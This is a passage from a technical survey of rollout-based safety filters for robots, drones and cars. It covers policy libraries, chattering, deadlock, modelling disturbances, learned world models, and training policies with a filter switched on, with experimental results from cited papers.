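3. For each remaining policy, it finds the actions that don't let that margin fall too fast, as a backup control barrier function does. It discards a policy if no such action exists.
4. It selects the policy that leaves the largest range of permitted actions, and sends the motors the permitted action closest to the proposed one.
5. If no policy is left, it applies the one with the largest margin as a last resort, without any guarantee.

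In the wall example with α = 5, the braking fallback permits everything from full braking to an acceleration of 0.3, which is 57.5 per cent of the range. A fallback that permitted 80 per cent would be chosen instead, even if its nearest permitted action was further from the proposed one. The library can also include the task policy. Then, if the task policy's rollout is safe, the filter doesn't have to evaluate the policy's actions using an unnecessary retreat.

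Kim, Okamoto and colleagues compared the filters in four simulated tasks. In a hospital, a robot with a top speed of 2.85 metres per second met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved at 3 metres per second, so it had to shelter in a side room. On a highway, a car at 10 metres per second came to a patch of ice with obstacles on it. In the other two tasks, a drone flew among moving obstacles, once in a warehouse and once in open space. Each figure is the share of 100 runs that succeeded.

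| Task | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function | Policy library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4% | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| Icy road | 20–27% | 18–24% | 38–66% | 100% |
| Drone in a warehouse | 23% | 32% | 26% | 100% |
| Drone in open space | 0% | 0% | 85% | 100% |

The ranges cover three choices of fallback for the car: braking, moving left and moving right. In these tasks gatekeeper did little better than shielding, and slightly worse on ice, because changing conditions made its single fallback useless.

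The comparison partly tests the manoeuvres rather than the filters. In the hospital, the filters with one fallback could only make the robot retrace its route, while the library included manoeuvres for entering nearby rooms. But two other filters that could choose among several fallbacks succeeded in 0 and 1 per cent of the hospital runs. They chose the fallback that changed the proposed action least, which tended to keep the robot on course until it was too late to escape. In open space, a version of the filter with a single fallback succeeded in 99 per cent of runs, so the library added almost nothing.

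The drone in the warehouse was safer with more policies. With 4 flight directions plus hovering and the task policy, 8 per cent of runs failed, and with 64 directions none did. The average computing time rose moderately, from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds. In the hardware tests, the drone's filter had 20 policies and took about 32 milliseconds per check on the onboard computer. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so these tests didn't include the errors of onboard sensors.

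#### How much a library can guarantee

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues prove that the library contains a safe manoeuvre if one of its policies stays close enough to a manoeuvre that avoids every obstacle. For example, if a manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by 30 centimetres, and a policy keeps the robot within 20 centimetres of where that manoeuvre would put it at each moment, the policy clears the obstacles by at least 10 centimetres. Narrow gaps leave less clearance, so they need a library with many similar manoeuvres. The filter can't compute whether its library meets this condition, so it tests the policies it has.

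The theorem covers only the horizon, and most of these fallbacks have no certified terminal safe set, so the filter has the same weakness as the two-step check. On the icy road, the horizon was 3 seconds, but friction on the ice was a quarter of normal, so stopping from 10 metres per second would take at least 4.1 seconds if the car stayed on it. A braking rollout could count as safe even though it ended with the car still sliding towards an obstacle. At the next step, the filter might find no acceptable policy. In the hospital, 12 per cent of runs ended in a collision or without a permitted action.

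The guarantee without a time limit applies again if every policy is a certified fallback, the map and the equations of motion stay the same, and the margins change smoothly enough for the condition on h to hold. The policy selected at one step then remains available at the next. An engineer can come close to this guarantee by keeping a certified stop in the library and using uncertified manoeuvres only when the stop fails.

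### Planning a recovery that serves the task

A fallback that only stops the robot does not help it complete the task. If a pillar blocks the direct route to a goal, the robot stops in front of the pillar, even though it could drive around it. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fallback's action with a planned one wherever possible.

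The filter checks the task policy's action as usual. If the check fails, a planner searches through sequences of actions, which were five steps long in the experiments. It considers only sequences in which every state is recoverable with the plain fallback. Among these, it picks the one with the highest sum of the reward over the planned steps and the estimated reward afterwards. A neural network trained with the task policy provides the estimate. The robot carries out the first action, and the filter starts again. If the planner finds no sequence, the plain fallback takes over. The induction proof still holds because every planned action leads to a recoverable state.

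Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. In some, the robot had to pass through a gap in a rotating circular wall. The filter with the planner intervened 76 per cent less often than plain shielding. The paper's results for the individual tasks average about 21 interventions per run with the planner and 90 without, although the averages stated in its text are 24.7 and 124.1. Part of the reduction came from the task policy learning from the planner's actions during training.

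They also prove that the reward lost through interventions is at most proportional to γⁿ, where n is the planning depth and γ, slightly below 1, is the discount factor applied to rewards at each step. At γ = 0.99, planning five steps ahead lowers this bound by only about 5 per cent, so the theorem explains little of the improvement. The estimate of later reward probably matters more. Early in training, when that estimate was still poor, one robot spent much of a run stuck at the second of two walls.

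Planning took 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised, single-threaded Python, which is four control steps for the robot in the wall example. A real robot would need a faster planner and would have to use the plain fallback whenever a plan was late. Like basic shielding, the method assumes an exact simulation.

### Chattering

An intervention doesn't change the task policy's goal. If the policy keeps steering towards danger, control can switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the robot in the wall example starts at 0.60 metres instead of 0.50. It accelerates for one step, brakes for four, accelerates again for one and brakes for three. Its motors switch from full acceleration to full braking twice in less than a second. A drone whose task policy steers it along a path just beyond a boundary can chatter for as long as it flies.

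Chattering wears out motors and can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers usually measure a robot's behaviour under smoother commands. Rapid switching can produce motions that the simulator doesn't predict well, and the real error may then exceed what the filter allows for.

One way to reduce oscillation near the safety boundary is to minimise several corrections together. An ordinary predictive filter makes the smallest possible change to the next action, even if a much larger change will follow. A multi-step filter simulates what the task policy would do over the next M steps and minimises the sum of the squared corrections, so it begins to correct earlier. On a small real drone with M = 10, this reduced the average oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

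A simpler approach is to penalise every change in the command, but this also alters safe actions. The filter would slow the robot even when the task policy moves it quickly for a good reason, far from any obstacle. Limiting how much the command may change per step has the same drawback and needs careful tuning.

If the engineer smooths the commands after the filter, the rollout has to include the smoothing, because otherwise the real robot brakes later than the simulated one. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues smoothed their drone's target acceleration with a time constant of 0.25 seconds so that it didn't jump when the filter switched its output, and they simulated both the smoothing and the motors in every rollout.

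#### Small corrections or a late takeover

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a smooth filter with a switching one on human drivers. Eighty-three participants drove a racing simulator, first for five minutes without help and then for ten minutes with a smooth filter, a switching filter or none. Both filters used the same learned safety score. The switching filter took over completely at the last moment, while the smooth one looked for the action closest to the driver's own that kept the score from falling too fast.

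| Measure | Smooth filter | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smooth filter intervened more often than the switching filter but made smaller changes. Drivers felt more in control and more satisfied with it, and their cars moved less jerkily. They had significantly fewer failures with it than without a filter. They also had fewer failures than with the switching filter, but that difference could be due to chance. Lap times did not differ significantly.

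Early action seems acceptable when it is small. F-16 pilots wanted the ground-collision system to wait until the last moment, but that system performs a full pull-up when it activates, which ruins a manoeuvre if it comes early.

The study is only indirect evidence for rollout-based filters on learned controllers, because its filters were value-based and people took the place of the task policies. Abrupt interventions don't cause a neural network discomfort, but small corrections can push the robot into positions the network wasn't trained on. Römer and colleagues avoid this problem by braking along the planned path.

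#### Hysteresis

A switching filter can reduce chattering with *hysteresis*, a stricter condition for returning control to the task policy than for letting it keep control. For example, the filter might let the task policy continue while the lowest g in the rollout is at least zero, but return control after a rejection only when that value is at least 10 centimetres. With this rule, the robot that starts at 0.60 metres accelerates once, brakes for six consecutive steps and stops 13 centimetres from the wall. Keeping the fallback in control longer is always safe, because it only extends a manoeuvre that the filter has already checked.

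Hysteresis makes the filter less permissive. This robot stops 10 centimetres earlier than it would without hysteresis and can't move any closer to the wall, which would be a problem if it had to dock there. Keeping the fallback active for a minimum time, such as half a second, avoids a permanent gap but may still allow slow oscillation. The engineer can also reduce switching by training the task policy with the filter switched on, since Oh and colleagues attribute chattering to task policies that don't take the filter into account.

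### Deadlock

A robot that the filter has stopped may never move again. Suppose the task policy has no memory and always outputs the same action in the same state. The filter rejects the action and the fallback holds the robot still. The state is the same at the next step, so the policy outputs the same action and the filter rejects it again. The robot in the wall example gets stuck this way.

A robot can get stuck while still moving. In the rotating-wall tasks of Banerjee and colleagues, plain shielding repeatedly pushed the robot back from the first gap. In the hardest version, most robots still couldn't get past the first wall at the end of training. In many of the tasks, interventions became more frequent during training because the task policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem in early self-driving cars, some of which ended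 up taking the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap in traffic.

The filter can't resolve a deadlock by relaxing its check, so another part of the program has to detect the deadlock and then propose something different. A simple test is whether the robot has made no progress towards its goal for two seconds while the filter rejected most of the 20 proposed actions. Measuring progress rather than speed also catches a robot that keeps retreating and returning.

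If the task policy samples its actions from a distribution, the program can draw several, simulate each and execute one that passes. This is quick, but the more actions the program tests, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass because of a simulation error. The program can reduce that risk by choosing the action with the largest margin instead of the first that passes.

If no action from the task policy passes the filter, the robot needs a new plan. If the task policy accepts intermediate goals, a route planner can mark the blocked passage as closed and send the robot another way. For the many learned policies that don't, a separate controller can drive the robot to a different starting position and let the task policy try again, or a planner like that of Banerjee and colleagues can steer the robot around the obstacle. The filter has to check these actions too, so that a bad plan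 only delays the robot and doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

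## Allowing for errors in the simulation

The induction proof for rollout filters assumes that the robot moves exactly as the simulator predicts. No real robot does, and a modest error can turn an accepted action into a collision. In the braking example, the robot is 0.50 metres from a wall and moving at 1.0 metre per second. If its brakes are 20 per cent weaker than the simulated ones, it decelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2. The filter still accepts the first acceleration, because the simulated robot can then stop 0.03 metres from the wall. After accelerating, the real robot is 0.39 metres from the wall and moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.45 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.44 metres per second.

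Starting every rollout from a freshly measured state doesn't prevent this. After one step of braking, the robot is 0.278 metres from the wall at 1.04 metres per second, and the simulator still predicts a stop just before the wall. After another step, the robot has 0.182 metres left, and the simulator predicts that it needs 0.194 metres to stop. The fallback is already braking fully, and the robot has no better option.

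The remedy is to add a *disturbance* to the simulator, a variable d that stands for whatever the model gets wrong, such as weak brakes, wind or a push. The next state then depends on the state x, the action u and the disturbance:

next state = f(x, u, d).

The engineer sets limits on d, and the filter should accept an action only if the fallback works for every disturbance within them. For the robot and the wall, the worst case is that the brakes are always at their weakest, so one rollout with a deceleration of 1.6 covers all the others. Braking from speed v then takes v²/3.2 metres instead of v²/4, so the filter leaves 25 per cent more room to stop at every speed. At a given distance from the wall, it allows about 11 per cent less speed, even if the brakes are in perfect order.

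For a walking robot, the worst case is much harder to find. A push can come from any side, and one that is harmless while all four feet are on the ground may topple the robot in mid-stride.

### Simulating against a trained opponent

The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues uses a neural network to find bad disturbances. They train two networks against each other in a simulator. One is the fallback, which should bring a four-legged robot into a low, stable stance. The other is an opponent that chooses a force of up to 50 newtons and the point on the robot's torso where it acts. The fallback's training maximises the outcome of a run, and the opponent's training minimises it. The outcome is

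J = max over τ of min{ l(x_τ), lowest g up to τ }.

For each step τ, the formula takes the smaller of the target margin at that step and the lowest failure margin so far. J is the largest of these values over all steps. It is at least zero exactly when the robot reaches the stance at some step without having fallen before. The failure margin g is negative if a corner of the torso comes within 10 centimetres of the ground or a knee comes within 5 centimetres.

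On the real robot, the filter runs the usual rollout, but with the opponent pushing the simulated robot throughout. If the simulated robot still reaches the stance within three seconds, the task policy keeps control for the next ten control steps. One rollout is enough because the opponent's pushes already create the bad case, which makes it practical to simulate all 36 state variables in a standard physics engine.

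Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 by pulling the robot with a rope and making it cross foam mounds and a slope. The training included pushes but took place only on flat ground. They compared the filter with a value-based one that used the score learned in the same training.

| Measure | Gameplay filter | Value-based filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
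| Pulling: pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Pulling: lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: time to the goal in successful runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

With the gameplay filter, the robot fell only under forces above the 50 newtons used in training. The filtered robot took two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground as the unfiltered robot did when it stayed upright. The task policy was a simple hand-written gait, which makes the filter look better in the comparison with "no filter". On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filtered gait survived 8 of 10 runs, compared with 7 for the manufacturer's walking controller.

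Training against an opponent prepares a fallback much better than training with random forces. A fallback trained with random variation failed at 43 newtons from one direction, while the one trained against the opponent withstood at least 100 newtons in all four directions tested. Suppose one push in ten is badly timed and ten such pushes in a row topple the robot. Random sampling would produce that sequence about once in ten billion tries, but an opponent can learn to produce it.

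A fall in a gameplay rollout is stronger evidence than a survival. A fall means that a disturbance within the limits defeats the fallback in simulation, which gives a concrete reason for the rejection. Survival shows only that this particular opponent couldn't topple the simulated robot, and a stronger one might. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new opponent specifically against the finished filter. The robot stayed up in 3 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 84 to 89 per cent under random forces, so the opponent inside the filter had missed many dangerous disturbances. The researchers advise against relying on the method alone in a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

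Better training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *MAGICS* (2024) introduced a version of the two-player training that provably converges, and its fallback was consistently more robust than the previous best in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. But the proof guarantees only a local solution, in which small changes to either network bring no improvement, so a very different attack could still succeed. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this training for robots that compete with each other, and its filter simulates the worst action the learned opponent can find.

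### Computing every reachable state

A filter can avoid relying on an opponent by covering all disturbances at once. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, the work on which the gameplay filter builds, trained a fallback against an opponent but left the opponent out of the final check. The check has five steps:

1. Simulate the proposed action and then the fallback for H steps, with no disturbance. The result is a reference path.
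2. Compute a tracking controller that steers the robot back whenever it strays from this path. Its correction is proportional to the deviation.
3. Compute, for each step, a set R that contains every deviation the permitted disturbances can cause.
4. Place each set around the reference path, enlarge it by the robot's outline and check that it touches no obstacle. Also check that the corrections stay within what the motors can do.
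5. If all sets pass, execute the proposed action and store the tracking controller. Otherwise, continue with the controller stored at the last successful check.

The sets follow from each other by the rule

R(k+1) = A·R(k) ⊕ B·D ⊕ E,

where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The matrix A turns the deviations at one step into those at the next, with the tracking controller already at work. D is the set of permitted disturbances, and B converts them into deviations. E covers the error from treating the robot's equations as linear near the path.

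Each step adds new disturbances to the earlier ones, so the sets grow with the horizon. How fast they grow depends on A. Suppose the deviation is a single number, A is a number that multiplies it at each step, and each step adds a disturbance of at most 1 centimetre.

| Factor A | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (deviations grow by themselves) | 15.9 cm | 57.3 cm | No limit |
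| 1 (no correction) | 10 cm | 20 cm | No limit |
| 0.8 (the controller removes a fifth) | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm | 5 cm |

A good tracking controller therefore keeps the sets small, but it needs spare motor power. If the reference path uses full braking, the controller can't correct for weak brakes by braking harder. An uncertainty of 0.4 metres per second squared then produces a position error of 0.2t² metres after t seconds, which is 5 centimetres after half a second and 20 centimetres after one second. A fallback that brakes at 80 per cent of full braking leaves room for corrections but lengthens the reference path.

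*ISAACS* proves that a car starting in a state that passes the check stays safe for at least H + 1 steps under any permitted disturbance. Each time the check passes again, this period restarts. For safety without a time limit, the whole set of states the car could reach must also end up inside a terminal safe set that is invariant despite the disturbances.

Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car with five state variables, on a road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles. They chose this car because five variables are few enough to compute an exact solution, on a grid of 91 million cells, which supplied the worst possible disturbance at every moment. They started the car from 395 states in which the task policy alone would have failed. The filter with reachable sets and a horizon of 50 steps kept the car safe every time. A direct rollout against the learned opponent kept it safe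 in 99 per cent of runs, and the learned safety score did so in 94 per cent. The learned score also reached 100 per cent with a hand-tuned threshold, but tuning the threshold requires knowing which runs fail.

Despite the 99 per cent figure, comparison with the exact solution showed that the rollout against the learned opponent passed as safe 12 per cent of the states in which the fallback would fail under the worst disturbance. The 12 per cent comes from one cross-section of the state space, where the car drives straight ahead at 1 metre per second.

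Reachable sets make a filter much stricter. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the *ISAACS* filter overrode the task policy about five times as often as the exact filter would have. The guarantee depends on how well the sets cover the linearisation error E. The theorem requires a proper bound on E, but Hsu and colleagues instead enlarged the disturbance limits by 5 per cent in their experiments. The error would be even harder to bound for a legged robot, because its equations change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and a linear approximation made before contact is a poor guide to the motion afterwards.

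### Settling for a high probability

Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no natural limit, and a filter that assumed a limit high enough to cover every gust would leave the robot unable to move. If the engineer knows how likely each disturbance is, the filter can instead require the fallback to succeed with high probability.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the basic check to handle random disturbances. Its fallback plans a path to a state of rest and follows it with a predictive controller. The filter simulates this fallback N times, each with random disturbances. At each time step, it draws the smallest box around the N simulated states, and together the boxes form a tube. The filter accepts the action if the whole tube is free of failures and the last box lies inside the terminal safe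 set.

The number of rollouts determines how much the tube is worth. In a state space with n variables, a box misses at most a share ε of the possible states, with confidence 1 − δ, if

N ≥ (n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε².

For four variables, an ε of 1 per cent and a δ of 0.1 per cent, this requires about 630,000 rollouts at every check. The formula is pessimistic, because a new rollout can fall outside the smallest box around the samples only by passing one of its 2n faces. Adding up the risk at each face gives a requirement of (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ), or about 7,200 rollouts. Li and Bastani used 1,500 in their experiments, for which their formula guarantees an ε of only 16 per cent. The risks of successive time steps add up, so the bound no longer guarantees anything after seven steps, when the total exceeds 100 per cent.

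The experiments went better than the bound suggests. They used a cart with a pole and two kinds of particle moving among obstacles, all with small random errors in their speeds. Each test covered 50 scenarios with three random seeds. The plain check, which simulates without disturbances, was only slightly safer than no filter. With the tube, no run failed, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell by about 20 per cent for the particle with the more difficult equations of motion.

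To make the method fast enough, Li and Bastani computed the tube once from a fixed starting state and reused it everywhere. They also estimated the terminal safe set from simulated runs rather than proving that it was invariant. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without the shortcuts, the guarantee would apply to each decision separately. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a small risk per decision can add up to a large risk over a day.

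#### Learning the errors from data

Sampling requires a known distribution of disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes this requirement by learning the robot's motion from its own data. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows with distance from past measurements. The filter therefore becomes stricter in situations the robot hasn't met.

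The check replaces thousands of rollouts with one calculation. It starts from the measured state and its sensor noise, and predicts the mean and spread of the state one step later. It treats the result as a normal distribution and repeats this step over the whole horizon, with a simple linear controller as the fallback. It then draws an ellipsoid of z standard deviations around each mean. The filter accepts the action if no ellipsoid contains a failure state and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set. For a risk of 0.01 per cent per decision, z is 3.72. Over 1,000 decisions the risks add up to at most 10 per cent, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least 90 per cent.

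An engineer who copies this formula should check the value of z, which comes from a normal distribution for a single variable. With four variables, an ellipsoid of 3.72 standard deviations contains about 99.2 per cent of the states rather than 99.99 per cent. To contain 99.99 per cent, the ellipsoid would have to extend to 4.85 standard deviations.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks. Some failures occurred early in training, while the model's uncertainties were still wrong, but none occurred once the model had enough data. The early failures are a serious drawback for a robot that has to collect its first data in the real world. The method also assumes that the engineer already has a working fallback and a terminal safe set for a machine whose equations are unknown.

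In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The linear fallback can stabilise it only very close to its resting posture, so the filter rejected every action. The robot stood still for 1,000 steps, never fell, and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. If a results table listed only safety and score, this would look like a success.

### Rollouts in learned world models

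All these methods need equations or a physics engine to which they can add a disturbance. Many household tasks have neither, so a filter for them would have to run its rollouts in a learned world model, like the one Nakamura and colleagues trained on images of a bag of sweets. No one has bounded the errors that such a model makes.

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) examined how accurate the filter's model must be. He first gave the filter a perfect model by using the same simulator for both the robot and the filter. He then either replaced that model with learned ones or gave it slightly wrong positions.

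The task policies were vision-language-action models that handle objects on a simulated table. They output chunks of ten actions, or half a second of movement, and execute the first five. A run counts as unsafe if the arm moves a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, presses with more than 200 newtons, collides with itself or tilts a carried object too far. At each decision, the filter works as follows:

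1. It simulates the chunk that the policy proposes. If no limit is broken, the robot executes it.
2. Otherwise it simulates 15 other chunks that the policy generates from different random numbers, and selects the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two short fallback movements, one that lifts the gripper by about 2 centimetres and one that also moves it away from the nearest bystander object. It executes one of them if that reduces the violations.

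This filter simulates only half a second ahead and doesn't require the robot to reach a terminal safe set, so it can't guarantee safety even with a perfect model.

The filter still helped in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, raising the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. For the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, safe runs rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, while completed tasks fell from 88 to 83 per cent. Most of this gain remained without comparing many chunks. A version that went straight to the two fallback movements whenever the proposed chunk was unsafe came within 3.5 points of the full filter on LIBERO-10, and within 0.8 on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks. In over 40 per cent of the dangerous decisions, none of 64 chunks from the policy was safe.

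#### Small errors in position

Bolla then shifted the objects in the filter's copy of the scene by random amounts, with standard deviations of 0.45, 0.9 and 2.7 millimetres in each horizontal direction, giving median displacements of 0.53, 1.06 and 3.18 millimetres. The largest shifts removed 70 per cent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34 per cent on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, the results at all three levels were too uncertain to distinguish from those of the perfect model.

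Part of the loss occurs because the shift itself can place an object more than 5 millimetres from its starting point. The copy then registers the limit as broken before the robot does anything, so the filter can't flag a new violation. When Bolla measured displacement from the shifted position instead, the loss on LIBERO-Spatial dropped from 70 to 39 per cent. The rest came from wrong predictions of what the arm would touch.

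Such errors impair the detection of unsafe chunks much less than the choice of a safe alternative. On saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, the simulator still flagged almost all the decisions in which the proposed chunk was unsafe. But its success rate at choosing a safe alternative fell from 100 to 61 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a random choice. Two chunks from the same policy often differ by only a few millimetres, so an error of that size can reverse their ranking.

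The median error of a real vision system does not reliably predict how much of the safety gain will be lost. A network that read positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for bystander objects, about the same as the smallest artificial shift, yet it lost 6.5 points more of the safety gain. Its errors had a long tail, reaching 3.4 millimetres in the worst tenth of cases and 19.5 for the objects the robot was handling. In a quarter of all decisions, these errors made the filter register a limit as already broken. Errors in the physics also mattered, and on LIBERO-10 a 10 per cent error in friction worsened the choice of chunk more than a median position error of 9.4 millimetres did.

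#### Learned models against the simulator

The learned replacements for the simulator did much worse. Bolla trained six networks to predict whether a chunk would break a limit, using 46,202 decisions that the simulator had labelled. Each network's score was the probability that it rated a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across all decisions, the five networks that received the chunk as input scored between 0.78 and 0.86, but the sixth, which received only the state of the scene, also scored 0.86. The networks had therefore learned to recognise dangerous situations rather than dangerous actions. When comparing the 16 chunks available in one situation, the five scored at most 0.56.

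Models that predict the future explicitly were no better. A learned model of how objects move scored 0.57 on the same comparison, and a world model based on image features scored 0.46. Cosmos Policy, which generates video of what will happen, predicted the final positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 millimetres, compared with 5.8 millimetres for assuming that nothing moves.

These results don't rule out learned models in general. The training data came from a single policy, and only 1,641 of the decisions included both safe and unsafe chunks. A network can learn to choose only from decisions of that kind. But anyone who wants to run rollouts in a world model should test whether it can rank actions within one situation, because a high score across mixed situations is weak evidence that it can.

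The perfect model isn't a practical alternative either. When the proposed chunk was unsafe, the simulations took five to eight seconds on an eight-core machine, but the robot needs a decision every quarter of a second.

#### World models that imagine wrongly

A world model can fail in two ways that call for different allowances. Its training data may not cover a situation, in which case its prediction can bear no relation to what would really happen. Or the data may cover the situation well, but the outcome depends on something the camera doesn't show.

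*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) handles unfamiliar situations by treating high uncertainty as a failure. The filter steers the robot away from states where the model's predictions are unreliable, just as it steers away from collisions. A rollout-based filter could do the same by including an uncertainty margin in g, but it would also keep the robot out of harmless situations that are missing from the training data.

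Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, again use an opponent, this time to account for hidden causes. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. A world model trained on such data predicts a distribution of outcomes, and a filter that relies only on the model's usual prediction will be too optimistic.

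Pushing the prediction in an arbitrary direction doesn't work, because most changes to a latent state don't correspond to anything that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy illustrate this with a simulated car whose steering sometimes turns the wrong way. Turning right past an obstacle is risky because the car may go left, but driving straight is safe because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. An opponent that could alter the prediction freely would make the predicted car swerve into the obstacle even when driving straight, and the filter would reject the one safe action.

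They therefore restrict the opponent in two ways. It may change the predicted distribution only by a limited amount, which they calibrate on recorded transitions with conformal prediction, the statistical method that Dixit and colleagues use to size clearances. It also must not produce states unlike anything in the training data. On a real Franka arm, a filter trained against this opponent reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. This filter is value-based, but a rollout could use the same opponent. As with the gameplay filter, the learned opponent may miss the worst case.

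### Choosing how much error to allow for

Every allowance makes the filter intervene more often, so the engineer should not simply choose generous limits. A good first step is to separate errors that stay constant from errors that change. Brakes that are weak in the morning, for example, will be weak all day. If a short test at the start of the shift shows a deceleration of 1.95 ± 0.05 metres per second squared, the filter can assume 1.9 instead of 1.6, which cuts the stopping distance from 1 metre per second from 31 to 26 centimetres. Wind and pushes need a lasting allowance, because measuring yesterday's wind does little to predict the next gust.

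Engineers can use a gameplay filter's log to find limits that are too wide. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each rejection comes with the simulated accident that caused it. If engineers replay these accidents and find that most involve a hard sideways push in a warehouse where nobody comes near the robot, they can lower the limit on sideways forces. If the robot should avoid the accident, the rejection was right, even if it was inconvenient.

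#### Thresholds that follow the observed errors

Conditions also change while the robot works, for example when someone mops the floor. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts a learned filter's switching threshold according to how wrong the filter's recent predictions were. The same principle is easy to apply to a rollout.

Suppose the filter allows for a position error of q centimetres, and the engineer accepts that one prediction in ten may be off by more. After each prediction, the program compares it with where the robot actually went. If the error exceeded q, the program raises q by 0.9 centimetres. Otherwise it lowers q by 0.1. One increase cancels nine decreases, so q settles where one prediction in ten exceeds it. After T comparisons, the share of predictions that exceeded the allowance is exactly

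0.1 + (change in q since the start, in centimetres) / T.

If q has risen from 2 to 7 centimetres after 1,000 comparisons, the share is 10.5 per cent. This holds whatever causes the errors. When the floor dries, the robot can move freely again.

The rule controls how often predictions are wrong in the long run, not how often the robot crashes. It reacts only after an error, and the robot may hit the wall the first time it skids on the wet floor. With rollouts, the rule can also miss errors in the predicted braking. The filter relies on these predictions, but as long as it accepts the task policy's actions, the robot never carries out the simulated braking, so the program has no real braking to compare them with. A robot with worn brakes could drive for an hour without a recorded prediction error. The engineer can close this gap by having the robot brake hard every few minutes where it has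 plenty of room, though this briefly interrupts the task.

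## Training a policy with the filter switched on

So far, the task policy has already been trained before the filter checks it. An engineer who still has to train the policy can run the filter throughout training or add it only when the robot is deployed. Most such policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. The sum of the rewards over a run is called the return.

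Adding the filter after training is simpler. Training runs at full speed, and crashes in a simulator do no damage. But the policy learns on a robot that executes every command, and the filter later overrides some of them. If the policy has learned to pass pillars 1 centimetre away, the filter will interrupt it at every pillar. A policy trained with the filter can learn to avoid these interruptions. The filter also prevents accidents during training, which is essential if some of it takes place on a real robot. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that the policy may come to rely on the filter.

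In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the two approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their filter simulates ahead and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one it can find. When they trained with the filter on, they also reduced the reward each time the filter made a correction, and they started every run in a state from which the filter could find a way to safety. The highest possible return was 250.

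| Measure | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the filter on | 200.2 | 214.1 |
| Return with the filter off | 222.1 | 31.2 |
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 0.22% |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 11.6 ms |

With the filter on, the policy trained with it did 7 per cent better than the one trained without it. Adding a penalty for breaking limits to the unfiltered training raised its return to 210.3 and removed most of that advantage. Filtered training reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took about five times as long, so it needed roughly twice the computing time. On a real drone, the policy trained with the filter scored 20 per cent higher than one trained with neither filter nor penalty, and 1.5 per cent higher than one trained with the penalty alone.

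The drop from 214.1 to 31.2 confirms the warning about reliance. With a penalty ten times as large, the return was 210.7 whether the filter was on or off, but the drone still broke some limits without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) nevertheless proposes training with both a filter and a safety term in the reward, then deploying the policy alone. Its robots avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that made ordinary policies fail. Running the policy without the filter saves computing time on the robot, but nothing checks the policy's actions.

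### Why filtering was expected to harm learning

Many researchers have assumed that a filter slows learning and lowers final performance. One reason is that the safe action closest to the policy's proposal need not be the best safe action, as Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar and can avoid it by steering at least 10 degrees right or 15 degrees left. If a policy trained without the filter proposes to drive straight on, the filter steers 10 degrees right because that is the smaller change, even if that way is a dead end.

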